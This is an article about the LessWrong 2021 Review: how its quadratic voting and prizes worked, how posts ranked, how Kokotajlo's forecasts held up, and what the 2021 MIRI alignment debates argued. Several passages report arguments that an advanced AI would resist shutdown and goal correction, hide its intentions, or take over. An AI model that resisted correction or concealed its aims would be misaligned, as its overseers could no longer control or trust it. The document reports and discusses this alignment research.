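# The LessWrong 2021 Review and the Late 2021 MIRI Conversations

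## How the review worked

LessWrong is a public forum on reasoning and artificial intelligence, and one of the main places where researchers discuss alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Each year its users write reviews of posts from an earlier year and vote on which ones mattered. The 2021 Review, the fourth, covered posts written in 2021 and ran from December 2022 to early 2023. Its ballot included several of the Late 2021 MIRI Conversations, chat logs in which Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued with other researchers about how hard alignment is. It also included *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, the Alignment Research Center's report on how to get a model to report information it has learned.

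By 2015, activity on LessWrong had fallen to a fraction of its peak, according to a history of the site on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion board. A full-time team relaunched the site in late 2017. In 2021 that team became Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong and organised the review.

Karma, the running score that a post collects from ordinary up and down votes, mostly reflects how readers reacted when the post was new. On its page about the yearly review, LessWrong compares the process to peer review and explains that users vote when a post is one to two years old so that the hype has faded and its flaws have had time to surface. Reviewers ask whether the post still affects how they think or act, and whether later work has overturned it. The answers were also useful to Raymond Arnold, who ran the review and posts as Raemon. He wrote in *The 2021 Review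 Phase* that he wanted to know whether Lightcone's site maintenance, research retreats and other efforts had led to better thinking, which he could not learn from traffic figures.

In the early years, the vote had officially been about choosing posts for a printed book. That question was easy to understand, but it was unfair to important posts that were no fun to read or far too long to print. So the organisers asked voters to judge how important a post's contribution to the community's thinking had been, and decided themselves what to do with the winners. A dull but solid piece of empirical work could then earn money and an honourable mention without being printed.

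### From nomination to ballot

Preliminary voting opened on 1 December 2022. Anyone with an account created before January 2021 could nominate a 2021 post by voting on it, either on the post's page or from a list of everything they had upvoted. Because there were so many posts, the organisers used these votes to show reviewers where to spend their effort. The first review had considered about 1,500 posts and the 2020 review about 3,000, and *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* gives a total of 4,506 for 2021. The preliminary votes were not binding, and the organisers encouraged people to change their minds later.

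The stage closed two weeks later, at midnight Pacific time between 14 and 15 December. At least one user had read "until Dec 15" as including the 15th and logged on that afternoon, too late to take part.

Reviewing then ran for a month, until mid-January 2023. A review was a special comment evaluating a nominated post, and a post needed at least one to reach the final vote. Anyone could write one, including people whose accounts were too new to vote, but the organisers had not made this clear. One user wrote several reviews and then wrongly concluded that they had not been eligible. Another was about to leave the site, disappointed, when they found the rule in a comment thread. Authors could also review their own posts, and many did.

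Arnold paid for the reviews he found most useful. He asked reviewers for facts or rebuttals that a reader would not already have. He preferred a review that described two specific occasions when a post had helped, and how, to one that said only "This post has helped me a bunch". He also hoped for advice on fixing valuable but badly argued posts, and for attempts to explain how several posts fitted together. To get more people reviewing, he built a simplified page that listed the ten highest-placed posts still lacking a review, and he asked long-standing users to write three reviews each.

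In the last week of this phase, he recalculated the preliminary totals once so that people could see which posts were likely to win and deserved a careful look. He did not want a live count because voters who can see the totals change start to vote strategically.

When the month was up, Arnold opened the final vote in a comment. The organisers had designed the ballot to show each post's reviews so that voters would at least skim them before scoring the post. Even after the review deadline, users could still get an unreviewed post onto the ballot by going to its page and reviewing it during the final vote. Arnold had not planned this, but when he noticed it in an earlier year he decided not to change it.

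For the first time, the organisers accepted work published elsewhere, as long as someone made a post linking to it and told the moderators, who would backdate the post to 2021. They wanted to know how LessWrong's best posts compared with everything else its readers had read that year, even if the top post ranked only tenth. They also wanted influential outside ideas to get the same scrutiny as ideas from LessWrong. They admitted that this was a last-minute decision and might be a terrible one, and reserved the right to reverse it.

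Users put forward Lars Doucet's series on Georgism (the case for taxing land) from the blog Astral Codex Ten, and Scott Alexander's essay on ivermectin as a Covid treatment. Both reached the ballot. The rule made little difference for alignment. During the review phase, Lightcone published *Review AI Alignment posts*, a call for reviews. In the comments, one of the organisers conceded that they had not promoted the option much and had never asked researchers to submit alignment progress they thought noteworthy. The alignment writing in the 2021 Review is therefore mostly what people posted on LessWrong, and a strong paper that nobody linked there could not be included.

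### What a vote cost

Voters chose from seven settings: −9, −4, −1, 0, 1, 4 and 9. Zero meant no strong opinion, 1 meant "good", 4 meant "quite important" and 9 meant "extremely important". A 4 counted four times as much as a 1, and a 9 counted nine times as much.

Each voter had 500 points to spend. A vote of 1 used one point, a 4 used 10 and a 9 used 45. This kept people from giving 9s to everything, since a 9 for one post used points that could have supported many others. *2020 Review*, the guide to the previous year's final vote, gives the formula as k(k + 1)/2 points for a vote of strength k. That is the sum 1 + 2 + ... + k, so each extra unit of strength uses one more point than the last. This is a form of quadratic voting, in which the points needed for a vote rise roughly with the square of its strength.

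A voter who gives ten posts a 9 and five posts a 4 uses 450 points on the 9s and 50 on the 4s. This is exactly the 500-point budget, so every vote counts in full. If the voter gives an eleventh post a 9, the total rises to 545 points, or 1.09 times the budget. The system still accepts the ballot, but it divides the points behind every vote by 1.09 and recalculates each vote's strength. A vote of strength k uses k(k + 1)/2 points. Each 9 drops from 45 points to about 41.3, which gives a strength of about 8.6, and each 4 drops from 10 points to about 9.2, which gives a strength of about 3.8.

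The eleventh post gains 8.6 and the other fifteen lose about 4.9 between them, so the total weight of the ballot rises from 110 to a little under 114. The penalty for exceeding the points budget was therefore small, and a voter with many favourites had no strong reason to agonise over the last few.

The organisers said the scheme gave roughly the same total influence to every voter who used more than a certain number of points. This is true of the points themselves but not of the total weight of the votes. A voter who gave a 9 to all 149 posts on the final ballot would have each vote reduced to about 2.1, but the votes would still add up to nearly 320, almost three times the total of the careful ballot above. They would not change the ranking, because they would raise every post by the same amount, and a voter has to score posts differently to affect their order.

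The rules published for 2021 set these point amounts for the preliminary vote. They leave the scale for the final vote open, including the possibility of a finer one on which people could choose any strength they liked. That passage also refers to a "Best of 2020" collection, so it was probably left over from the year before, when the question was still open. The 2020 final vote used 1, 4 and 9 points and a budget of 500, and so did the 2022 one, as *Vote in the LessWrong review* describes. *Voting Results for the 2021 Review* shows the votes as dots of different sizes, which roughly stand for "good", "important" and "extremely important". The 2021 final vote therefore very likely worked the same way.

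The organisers said they would publish separate results for users with at least 1,000 karma. When Arnold allocated the prize money, he gave those users' votes three times the weight of everyone else's, as he explains in *Prizes for the 2021 Review*.

### How many took part

By the end of nominations, 139 people had cast 1,815 votes, about 13 each, and written 72 reviews. The final vote drew 238 people, which is small for a forum of LessWrong's size but much larger than the turnout for the first review. In *2018 Review*, Ben Pace counted 59 voters out of 430 eligible.

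The number of nominated posts is harder to pin down. *Voting Results for the 2021 Review* puts it at 452, of which 149 received a review. *The LessWrong 2022 Review*, looking back a year later, puts it at 291. The gap is too wide for a slip, and the likeliest explanation is that the two figures use different thresholds. A single positive vote was enough to put a post on the dashboard where others could vote on it, but it took two to carry the post into the review phase. Lightcone has used both counts at different times. The discussion-phase post of the *2020 Review* speaks of 402 posts with at least one upvote, while the 2022 results list the two thresholds side by side. Set next to those, the 2021 figures fall into place:

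| Stage | 2021 posts | 2022 posts |
|---|---|---|
| Published on LessWrong | 4,506 | 5,330 |
| At least one preliminary vote | 452 | 579 |
| At least two preliminary votes | 291 (probably) | 363 |
| At least one review | 149 | 168 |

The figure of 291 may be slightly low as a final count for 2021. For 2022, Lightcone reported 339 nominated posts just after nominations closed, but the final tally was 363, presumably because some posts received their second vote late. Either way, about one post in ten received any votes, and one in thirty reached the ballot.

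### What people complained about

Some users were disappointed when they looked through the year's posts. One went through everything from 2021 with more than 100 karma and found hardly any of it exciting in hindsight. Another, who owned and loved the first two years' books, looked at the 2021 list and wondered "but where are the good ones?" That comparison is a little unfair, since the books contained only the winners and the list contained everything. Arnold admitted to a little of the same disappointment but was not sure he trusted it. He thought the MIRI conversations, for one, had made real progress, but the progress was diffuse, so he had few separate posts to point to and had learned few discrete concepts.

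Arnold wanted the review to show whether one year had been worse than the one before, but it could not. The number of voters changed from year to year, and people did not vote consistently. The fixed budget was also a problem, because someone who used 500 points in a weak year and 500 in a strong one added the same total to both. The team had considered having users compare posts in pairs, but decided that it was too much engineering work. Arnold suggested a rough substitute, which was to divide each post's score by the number of voters and count how many posts passed some threshold. In the meantime, he changed the voting page to show earlier years' results so that people could compare by eye.

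A different user asked what to do about a post that was prominent and wrong. They wanted to give it a -1, but they also wanted it in the review because so many people had read it, and only positive votes moved a post forward. The organisers replied that at least two people should think a post is good before reviewers spend time on it, and that if nobody did after two years, dropping it was fine. They suggested that the user vote +1 for the moment and change the vote later. That would work for one determined voter, but an influential mistake that everybody had quietly abandoned would still drop out of the 2021 Review with no record of what had been wrong with it. The user thought a yearly "Mistakes Review" might be fun, and this would have addressed the problem directly.

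The vote labels also drew criticism. A positive vote meant that a post was important, and a negative vote meant that it was "misleading, harmful or unimportant". A false post and a true but trivial one could both receive a -4, so readers can tell little from a low score about why voters objected to a post unless a reviewer explained.

During the 2020 vote, a user had already pointed out that someone could give -1 to nearly all of that year's 122 posts for about 122 points and still have three-quarters of their budget left for favourites. Only relative position matters in a ranking, so lowering every other post by one would help the favourites while using few points. On the 2021 ballot, the same tactic would have used at most 149 points. During the 2022 vote, a user warned that a person who came to LessWrong only for AI, or only for everything else, could give +1 to one half of the list and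 -1 to the other. The 2021 ballot also mixed AI posts with posts on other subjects.

Users had nominated 88 alignment posts, and *Review AI Alignment posts* presented the LessWrong review as a way to test the kind of quality control that many in the field said they wanted. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher whom the post had named as one of those people, replied that he was not optimistic. He thought much alignment writing was conceptually confused or stated points without arguing for them, and that reviewers could fix this only if they reasoned better than the authors. He expected them to repeat old disagreements about whether a line of work was worth doing. He would have found it useful for someone to check the details, because that tells readers how far to trust the evidence. Buck Shlegeris, another researcher named in the post, largely agreed.

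One commenter objected that a reviewer need not be better than the author, only prone to different mistakes. Shah accepted the correction but kept his prediction. An organiser replied that if many people in the field thought each other confused, a review process might reasonably bring that into the open, and that individual thoughtful reviews were useful even if not everybody took part. The organiser also conceded that checking details closely might do more good soon after a post appears, and that a vote two years later is better suited to the broad question of whether the work mattered.

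## The final ranking and the prizes

Lightcone published the results on 1 February 2023 as a list of 149 posts. It numbered the entries from 0, so entry 9 is in 10th place. Four of the top ten are about AI: the *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* report, a MIRI conversation between Yudkowsky and the researcher Richard Ngo, and two posts by Daniel Kokotajlo, *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* and *What 2026 looks like*. Kokotajlo was then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group.

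| Place | Post | Author | Subject | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *Strong Evidence is Common* | Mark Xu | How often everyday life supplies very strong evidence | $800 |
| 2 | *"PR" is corrosive; "reputation" is not* | Anna Salamon | Keeping your good name versus managing your image | $800 |
| 3 | *Your Cheerful Price* | Eliezer Yudkowsky | The price at which you would gladly do a job for a friend | $600 |
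| 4 | *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* | Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra, Mark Xu | Getting a model to report what it knows | $600 |
| 5 | *This Can't Go On* | Holden Karnofsky | Why today's economic growth cannot last | $600 (declined) |
| 6 | *Rationalism before the Sequences* | Eric S. Raymond | Forerunners of LessWrong's ideas | $600 |
| 7 | *Lies, Damn Lies, and Fabricated Options* | Duncan Sabien | Choices that look available but are not | $600 |
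| 8 | *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* | Daniel Kokotajlo | What AI people could build with a trillion times more computing power | $600 |
| 9 | *What 2026 looks like* | Daniel Kokotajlo | A year-by-year forecast of AI | $600 |
| 10 | *Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty* | Richard Ngo, Eliezer Yudkowsky | How hard alignment is | $600 |

Thirteen of the top 50 posts are mainly about AI systems, their future or their alignment. Including *Finite Factored Sets* and *Selection Theorems*, theory that alignment researchers wrote as groundwork, brings the count of AI posts to 15. Both counts exclude Karnofsky's two posts on humanity's long-run future because their subjects are growth and the settling of the galaxy, although he wrote them for a series in which AI matters a great deal.

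### From votes to money

Arnold spent about a week on the results before he announced the prizes. He ranked posts by the weighted score, in which high-karma users' votes counted for more. According to *Prizes for the 2021 Review*, two posts scored well above the others, and six or seven formed a cluster below them. After that, the scores declined smoothly, with no obvious cutoff.

Arnold gave $800 to each of the two leaders and $600 to each of the next eight. The Ngo and Yudkowsky conversation scored below the cluster, but he included it because it was in the top ten and he thought it important. Posts from 11th to 27th place got $400 each, a cutoff he chose by eye. About 30 more got honourable mentions worth $100. He called this last cutoff the most arbitrary, since he had looked at how many medium and strong votes each post got from high-karma users and sometimes just used his own sense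 of its importance. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* came 70th and got $100, while *Bets, Bonds, and Kindergarteners* came 54th and got nothing.

The sums he listed for each author add up to $16,300. Karnofsky declined $1,000 to avoid a possible conflict of interest, which left $15,300. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, won the most, $2,800 for ten posts. Buck Shlegeris is listed as receiving $100, although none of his posts appears in the prize tiers. The missing post is almost certainly *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, which came 48th.

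*Elephant seal 2*, which consists of two pictures of elephant seals, came 38th. One reviewer reported that it had calmed their anger and made them a better person. Arnold openly made two exceptions here. He invoked his "dictatorial power" over the 2021 Review to refuse the post a prize, and he also refused one to a review of it that he had liked.

The other exception favoured Vanessa Kosoy, whose *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* came 51st and had too few medium and strong votes to qualify. It belongs to a programme that generalises probability theory for agents too small to model the whole world they live in. Arnold admitted that he did not really understand it, but he gave it $100 because each time someone explained it to him, he felt that it would one day be important. He told readers to take the award with a grain of salt.

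Arnold also thought the prizes were too small. He wrote that before FTX collapsed in November 2022, he would have wanted significantly larger ones that better reflected the posts' value and the effort behind them. The founder of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, had been a major donor to effective altruist causes. But Arnold was unsure how much the money meant to authors whose employers already paid them and gave them time to write.

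### Paying for reviews

Arnold had awarded $4,425 to reviewers by the time he wrote *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase*, and he later added $200. He paid $50 for a review that gave some detail about why a post had or had not worked, $100 for a serious attempt to evaluate it or for significant new information, and up to $200 for the best reviews. He also offered $300 to $1,000 for a very thorough review of a leading post, but nobody had written one yet. A student without a job said that $100 for a couple of hours' work was "a pretty big deal" and would get them to write a review they had given up on.

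One of the $200 prizes went to a user who checked a factual claim in *Core Pathways of Aging*. Wentworth had written that the effects of drugs that kill senescent cells (old cells that no longer divide) wear off soon after the patient stops taking them, and used this to argue that such cells are not a root cause of ageing. The reviewer found a report that a single short course of two of these drugs eased the effects of radiation on the leg for at least seven months, although the body clears the drugs within hours. Wentworth replied, and Arnold thought the exchange was worthwhile.

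Authors could earn money by reviewing their own posts, especially if they admitted mistakes. The user 1a3orn got $150 for grading the predictions in their explanation of EfficientZero, an algorithm that learns Atari games from very little play. 1a3orn had expected another algorithm to quickly beat it by at least 25%, but none had more than a year later. They had correctly predicted that researchers would turn to systems that handle many kinds of task. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who posts as TurnTrout, got $100 for reviewing his own advice on self-teaching, because he had data on how his attempts had gone.

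*The 2021 Review Phase* records that Arnold also gave $200 to nostalgebraist, a blogger who writes about language models, for a review of *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*. Arnold said he had not really understood the post until he read the review.

### A trillion times more computing power

An order of magnitude, or OOM, is a factor of ten, so 12 of them make a trillion. Kokotajlo asks readers to imagine that in 2016 a "Compute Fairy" makes every computer a trillion times faster. In the real world, training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, took about 10^23 arithmetic operations. In the imaginary one, developers can spend 10^35 on a single system, but they have only the ideas that people really had by 2020. Kokotajlo describes five projects they might try:

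- **OmegaStar**, a game-playing system the size of a human brain, which learns all 30,000 games in the Steam store and also reads the internet.
- **Amp(GPT-7)**, a giant language model that divides tasks among copies of itself. The developers run 50,000 versions of this arrangement, keep the best and repeat.
- **Crystal Nights**, a simulation of evolution in a virtual world, with conditions that favour intelligence. Cotra had estimated that repeating evolution would take 10^41 operations, so the developers would have to be a million times more efficient than nature.
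- **Skunkworks**, automated engineering that tests huge numbers of designs in detailed simulations.
- **Neuromorph**, a rough copy of a scanned brain. Simulating one for a year takes about 10^25 operations, so the developers can try ten billion variations.

He then gives a 90% chance that at least one project would produce transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He says he would give 99% if he trusted only his own reasoning.

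The number matters because of Cotra's forecasting model. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative system with the ideas of 2020, then projected how fast prices would fall, spending would rise and algorithms would improve. Her best guess was about a 50% chance that 10^35 operations would be enough. Someone who says 80% has to move 30 percentage points of probability from above 10^35 to below it. Kokotajlo argues that a good part of this has to go to the first six orders of magnitude, which developers will be able to afford soonest, because it would be odd to put it all just below 10^35. He estimates that going from 50% to 80% moves the median date for transformative AI from around 2050 to around 2040.

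In the review, nostalgebraist praised Kokotajlo for starting with an amount of computing power and asking what people could build with it. Forecasters usually pick a technology and ask how much computing power it would need, which assumes that the technology would be a sensible use of that much power. Kokotajlo's approach makes it much harder to overlook better or easier alternatives.

But nostalgebraist found the five examples unconvincing, because Kokotajlo describes what goes into the projects but says little about what they would produce. Someone could run a small version of Amp on GPT-3's training budget, with about 1,600 rounds of selection instead of 50,000. Nobody knows what either number of rounds would achieve, so the larger one is impressive only because it is large. The objection is a good one, because the 90% figure depends on readers feeling that, with five projects this enormous,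 one must work.

Kokotajlo agreed that the argument needed much more support. He had left some of it out for lack of time and space, and some because he was uneasy about arguing in public that particular designs for powerful AI would succeed. But he was dismayed that Arnold had come to understand the post through this review. He saw the post's main point as getting people to argue about one probability, and he had said so at the top of the post.

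Kokotajlo was more upset by a long review from 2021 by Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and a user called Gyrodiot. They thought his argument required the extra computing power to become available soon, but it was a thought experiment involving a fairy. Arnold accepted that the reviewers had been unfair on this point. He explained that he highlighted reviews he had got something out of, even if he did not agree with all of them. Kokotajlo still wanted the reviewers to be paid.

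### Rank and karma

The vote ranked posts differently from their karma scores. In a listing from 2025, *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* has 228 karma and *Gravity Turn* has 220, but they came 8th and 111th. *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* has 222 and came 61st, while *How factories were made safe* has only 187 and came 13th. The scores have changed since the review, because people can keep voting on a post for years and a high place in the review probably brings it new readers. But later votes can't easily explain a gap of a hundred places between posts with nearly equal karma.

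Some posts that were reviewed are missing from the list. One is Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, although Arnold paid Leon Lang $100 for a detailed review of it. Another is *Creating a Truly Formidable Art*, although its author won $100 for a self-review. Perhaps these posts had too few preliminary votes.

### *What 2026 looks like*, in hindsight

Kokotajlo published this forecast in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He wrote the most plausible story he could for 2022, then assumed it had happened and wrote 2023, and so on to 2026. He expected reality to diverge quickly. He wrote that anyone who wanted to hold that against him should produce an equally detailed story written in 2021 that had done better.

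In his story, chatbots become popular in 2022, and people become wildly excited about them in 2023. By 2024 the United States and China are using export controls to fight over chips, and the largest training run uses about 5×10^25 operations. Models write notes to themselves as they work, but tend to lose track of what they are doing. In 2025 developers care less about making models bigger and more about letting them run longer before they answer. Researchers set traps to see whether AIs will behave treacherously, and argue about the confusing results. Useful AI assistants arrive in 2026. By then, AI-driven propaganda and censorship are splitting the internet into four territories, ruled by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Putin.

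When users cast their final votes in early 2023, they could check the forecast for only the first of its five years. Kokotajlo's self-review, which earned him $100, began "I still think this is great". He had become a little less worried about propaganda, and thought the reception of ChatGPT had put his chatbot storyline back on trend. An AI had learned to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, three years before he expected.

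He also confirmed what many readers had missed, that AI takes over the world in his unfinished draft for 2027. People who thought advanced AI was more than 20 years away had told themselves the story sounded about right, without noticing where it was heading. One commenter objected to the pace he expected after that, and the thread went on to debate whether dismantling Mercury to build solar collectors would violate the second law of thermodynamics.

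*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, published by a LessWrong user in February 2025, graded 35 predictions for the first three years. The totals below correct a small addition error in the original.

| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The grader thought Kokotajlo had predicted technology better than society, and had been too cautious about what AI would be able to do. His figure for the largest training run was close. A commenter pointed out that xAI's Grok-2 had used about 3×10^25 operations. He wrongly predicted that excitement would fade in 2024 and that new factories would ease the chip shortage. Of seven factories that had opened since 2022, only three seemed able to make chips useful for AI, and none could make the most advanced ones.

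Scott Alexander was even more enthusiastic that spring. "He got it all right", he wrote of Kokotajlo in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. He listed as exceptions that the chip controls and the Diplomacy result had both come in 2022, and that the wave of propaganda had not come at all. Alexander was not a neutral judge, since he had helped Kokotajlo write the new scenario that the post introduced.

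In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), the editor Clara Collier reviewed the whole forecast with Kokotajlo. They agreed that he had foreseen AI assistants, chains of reasoning and systems in which several AI agents check each other's work. He had expected hundreds of millions of people to talk regularly to chatbots by 2026, and the real number was higher. He had expected developers to create agents by training language models on games, but they used mathematics, programming and web research instead. He now thinks he gave too little thought to the cost of having a model watch a video game. He said his forecast about propaganda had basically missed, although he was still unsure how much bots affect public opinion.

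Some of the grades are subjective. Kokotajlo had written that nobody would train anything substantially bigger in 2024. The 2025 grader counted this among Kokotajlo's most impressive predictions, while Collier counted it as a miss because some developers did train bigger models. The grader spent about an hour grading and relied mostly on intuition, and Collier was interviewing Kokotajlo. Nobody seems to have graded a rival forecast from 2021 in the same way, so it is hard to say how much better Kokotajlo did than other well-informed people would have. Still, his entry for 2025 is remarkably specific about the move from bigger models to longer reasoning, which had not yet happened when voters ranked the post 9th.

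This record unsettled Collier because it made her take the more frightening *AI 2027* more seriously. Asked how far it should change her mind, Kokotajlo answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." His scenario of a takeover in 2027 remains untested as of December 2026.

### What became of the results

When Lightcone announced the ranking, it promised "Best of 2021 Books / Sequences soon". The 2021 book apparently never came out, since LessWrong mentions printed books only for 2018, 2019 and 2020 on the Best of LessWrong page. That page collects the highest-ranked posts from every year since 2018, including 2021.

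Lightcone paid reviewers again in the 2022 Review. *First round of review prizes for this year* announced ten awards of $50 to $200, six of them to authors who had reviewed their own posts.

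## How the MIRI conversations fared

Between September and November 2021, MIRI hosted a series of arguments on the chat service Discord, most of them between Yudkowsky and people who thought him too pessimistic. Richard Ngo went first, and Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, moderated. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra, Holden Karnofsky, Rohin Shah, researcher Carl Shulman and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn joined later.

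MIRI published the transcripts "highly unedited and raw" to give readers a fairly unfiltered view of the debates. Rob Bensinger says in *2021 MIRI Conversations* that he edited and posted them. According to the introduction to the first log, by Ngo and Yudkowsky, the editing meant fixing typos and a few confusing sentences, and moving some messages to make the conversation easier to follow. MIRI cut nothing of substance except the names of people who did not want to be cited.

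The logs take patience to read. Yudkowsky had come with guesses about where Ngo's doubts lay, and Ngo had come with questions, so Yudkowsky often seems to dodge a question that he answers much later. He asked readers not to summarise the log with phrases like "Eliezer's main idea is", because what he argues depends on what the other person already accepts. He wanted them to report only that he had given a certain reply.

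### Plans that resist correction

Yudkowsky thought that, at best, only a few developers would have AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as humans) for between three months and two years. After that, so many would have it that one of them would destroy the world. He therefore thought one of the first developers would have to use its AGI for a "pivotal act" that prevents this. His usual example was building self-replicating nanomachines that melt all GPUs, the chips that run AI. He said he had a different act in mind that would be easier to align but would have to be about as powerful.

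Ngo proposed having the AI do alignment research faster than humans can. He thought an AI could understand the world much better than people do while being less "agentic", by which he roughly meant that it would have fewer large ambitions and be less able to pursue them for long. Evolution shaped humans to survive and compete, but developers can train an AI to answer questions. GPT-3 could already do some reasoning without being very agentic.

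Yudkowsky replied that alignment research was among the more dangerous jobs to give an AI, because it would have to write AI code and understand human psychology in great detail. He also doubted that developers could get the intelligence without the agency. In his view, solving a hard problem means searching through possible actions, predicting their results and picking one that scores well. He calls this "consequentialism" and thinks the same process works on machines, proofs and people. He compared it to a system that learns to drive red cars and can therefore also drive blue ones, whether or not its developers want that. They could perhaps train it to refuse to drive blue cars, but training it only on red cars would not make it unable to drive blue ones.

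Soares used the analogy of a laser to explain why such a system would resist correction. A plan aimed at a narrow, distant target is like a laser beam that will miss unless it can be refocused in fog and redirected around mirrors. But shutting the AI down scatters the beam as fog does, and changing the AI's goals deflects it as a mirror does. Developers would therefore need a plan that overcomes every obstacle except the ones humans put there to stop it. Soares thought this was a very unnatural thing to ask for.

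Ngo doubted that "consequentialism" was much use for predicting what real AI systems would do. Issawiki's *Late 2021 MIRI conversations*, a set of personal notes on the series, says he thought the concept was either wrong or a good deal messier to apply than Yudkowsky believed. For example, he argued that because evolution had barely optimised human brains for science, an AI as good at science as Einstein should be much easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world. Yudkowsky broadly accepted this, but said that people who did not know what the two skills had in common would overestimate how far they could push one without the other. When Ngo asked what they had in common, Yudkowsky said he had not had much luck explaining it to anyone. This is the weak point in Yudkowsky's side of the log, because he was asking Ngo to accept that a deep connection existed before anyone had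 shown it to him.

In the comments, a reader asked why an AI's values should be harder to train than its competence. The reader argued that if developers reward good answers while they can still understand them, both the values and the competence should carry over to harder questions. Someone replied that almost any complicated long-term reward teaches competence, but very few teach the right values. They added that an AI with roughly the right values may behave well while it is weak and do something strange once it is powerful. This mostly persuaded the reader.

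Another commenter thought Ngo's plan might still work. They reasoned that because humans can do useful alignment research but cannot perform a pivotal act, an AI at some level of ability should be able to do the research faster than humans and still be unable to perform the act. But they did not know whether AI would stay at that level long enough for this to help.

### Gradual or abrupt

The other main dispute was about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from somewhat useful to world-changing. The economist Robin Hanson had a similar argument with Yudkowsky on a blog in 2008. As Scott Alexander recounts in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Hanson expected a gradual change like the Industrial Revolution, with each invention helping people make the next.

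Christiano had defended a faster version of gradual change in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. He predicted that the world economy would double over some four-year period, growing by about 19% a year, before it first doubled in a single year. In the log by Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky went through the essay section by section. He expected growth to stay at around 5% a year until everyone suddenly died.

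Christiano argued that before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that is already almost as useful. Yudkowsky agreed that the slightly worse AI would come first but denied that it would be almost as useful. Chimpanzees, for example, have at least 95% of the brain machinery that humans have, but nowhere near 10% of the impact. A nuclear reaction dies out if each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times the size of the last, but grows without limit if each is 1.001 times the size. An AI has good reason to behave if it can hide 95% of what it is doing, but not if it can hide everything.

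Christiano replied to the chimpanzee example that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, so it is no surprise that usefulness appeared late and suddenly. AI developers are trying to make their systems useful, he argued, so they will add general abilities as soon as these help. Yudkowsky thought this showed only that AI might differ from evolution, and gave no reason to expect the particular smooth curve of progress that Christiano needed.

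Christiano expected bad coding assistants, then slightly less bad ones, and so on until they sped up programming a great deal. He thought that by the time AI contributed as much to research as humans did, its impact would take about a year to double, rather than weeks. He put spending on AI research at roughly $10 billion a year, plus $100 billion on hardware, and expected it to reach trillions. He thought no small team could then surprise everyone, because it would be competing with an industry that had already tried most of the obvious ideas. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model.

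Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding anything to bet on in the near term. Yudkowsky thought any given trend might continue or break, and complained that gradualists could predict benchmark scores but not the sudden new abilities that people care about. Christiano called this "totally bogus". He offered to predict revenue, jobs or performance on any test Yudkowsky chose, and suspected that Yudkowsky could not do the same.

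### Where they placed

Five instalments of the series appear in *Voting Results for the 2021 Review*, along with two companion posts that came out shortly before it:

| Place | Post | Subject | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | *Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty* | Pivotal acts and consequentialism | $600 |
| 35 | *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (companion) | Soares on how likely catastrophe is, and how soon | $100 |
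| 49 | *Yudkowsky and Christiano discuss "Takeoff Speeds"* | Gradual or abrupt progress | $100 |
| 58 | *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (companion) | What to do when the outlook is "incredibly grim" | None |
| 94 | *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* | An attack on Cotra's forecasting method | None |
| 100 | *Ngo and Yudkowsky on AI capability gains* | Whether consequentialism helps predict anything | None |
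| 107 | *Soares, Tallinn, and Yudkowsky discuss AGI cognition* | How an AI might hide its intentions | None |

Another six instalments from 2021 are missing. In three, Yudkowsky argues about AI progress, twice with Christiano and Cotra and once with Shulman. The others are a group discussion of technology forecasting, *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* and Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. Presumably nobody wrote the review each needed to reach the ballot. The last three logs came out in early 2022, so they were not eligible. They contain the end of Yudkowsky's arguments with Ngo and Christiano, and a conversation with Shah about why an AI's abilities might generalise better than its alignment.

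The missing posts made the ballot somewhat lopsided, since people could vote on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* but not on Karnofsky's reply to it. The post is a fictional dialogue in which Yudkowsky argues that forecasts based on brains and evolution, like Cotra's, are useless. Karnofsky replied that Cotra's report offered a soft upper limit on how long AGI would take, rather than a best guess, and did not assume today's methods would lead to AGI.

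Voting on each post separately works badly for a series. The second Ngo and Yudkowsky log continues the first, with the same two people on much the same subject, but it ranked 90 places lower. Perhaps it is worse, but many people probably never got that far. Voters who admired the whole series also had to choose how to support it. Giving the first log a 9 used 45 points. Giving four logs a 4 each would have used 40 points and added 16 to the series' total, but no single log would have risen as far. Raymond Arnold said the conversations had made progress "in a diffuse way", which is hard to reward by voting on individual posts.

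Arnold partly made up for this with the prize money. In *Prizes for the 2021 Review*, he said the first log was fairly hard to read and lacked easily digestible takeaways, but he gave it $600 because he thought it had started some of the most important conversations in alignment. The prize was in effect for the whole series, although only Ngo and Yudkowsky's post received it.

### What reviewers thought

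One reviewer, who had helped edit an early version of the first log, thought it might be the best of the logs. They agreed with most of what Yudkowsky and Soares said about why alignment is hard, but found the argument "closed off". People who accept it have much less idea what to do next and no shared plan to organise around, and many people's jobs and funding depend on its being false. For these reasons, the reviewer thought the field could not take the argument seriously, even though many of its members found it convincing.

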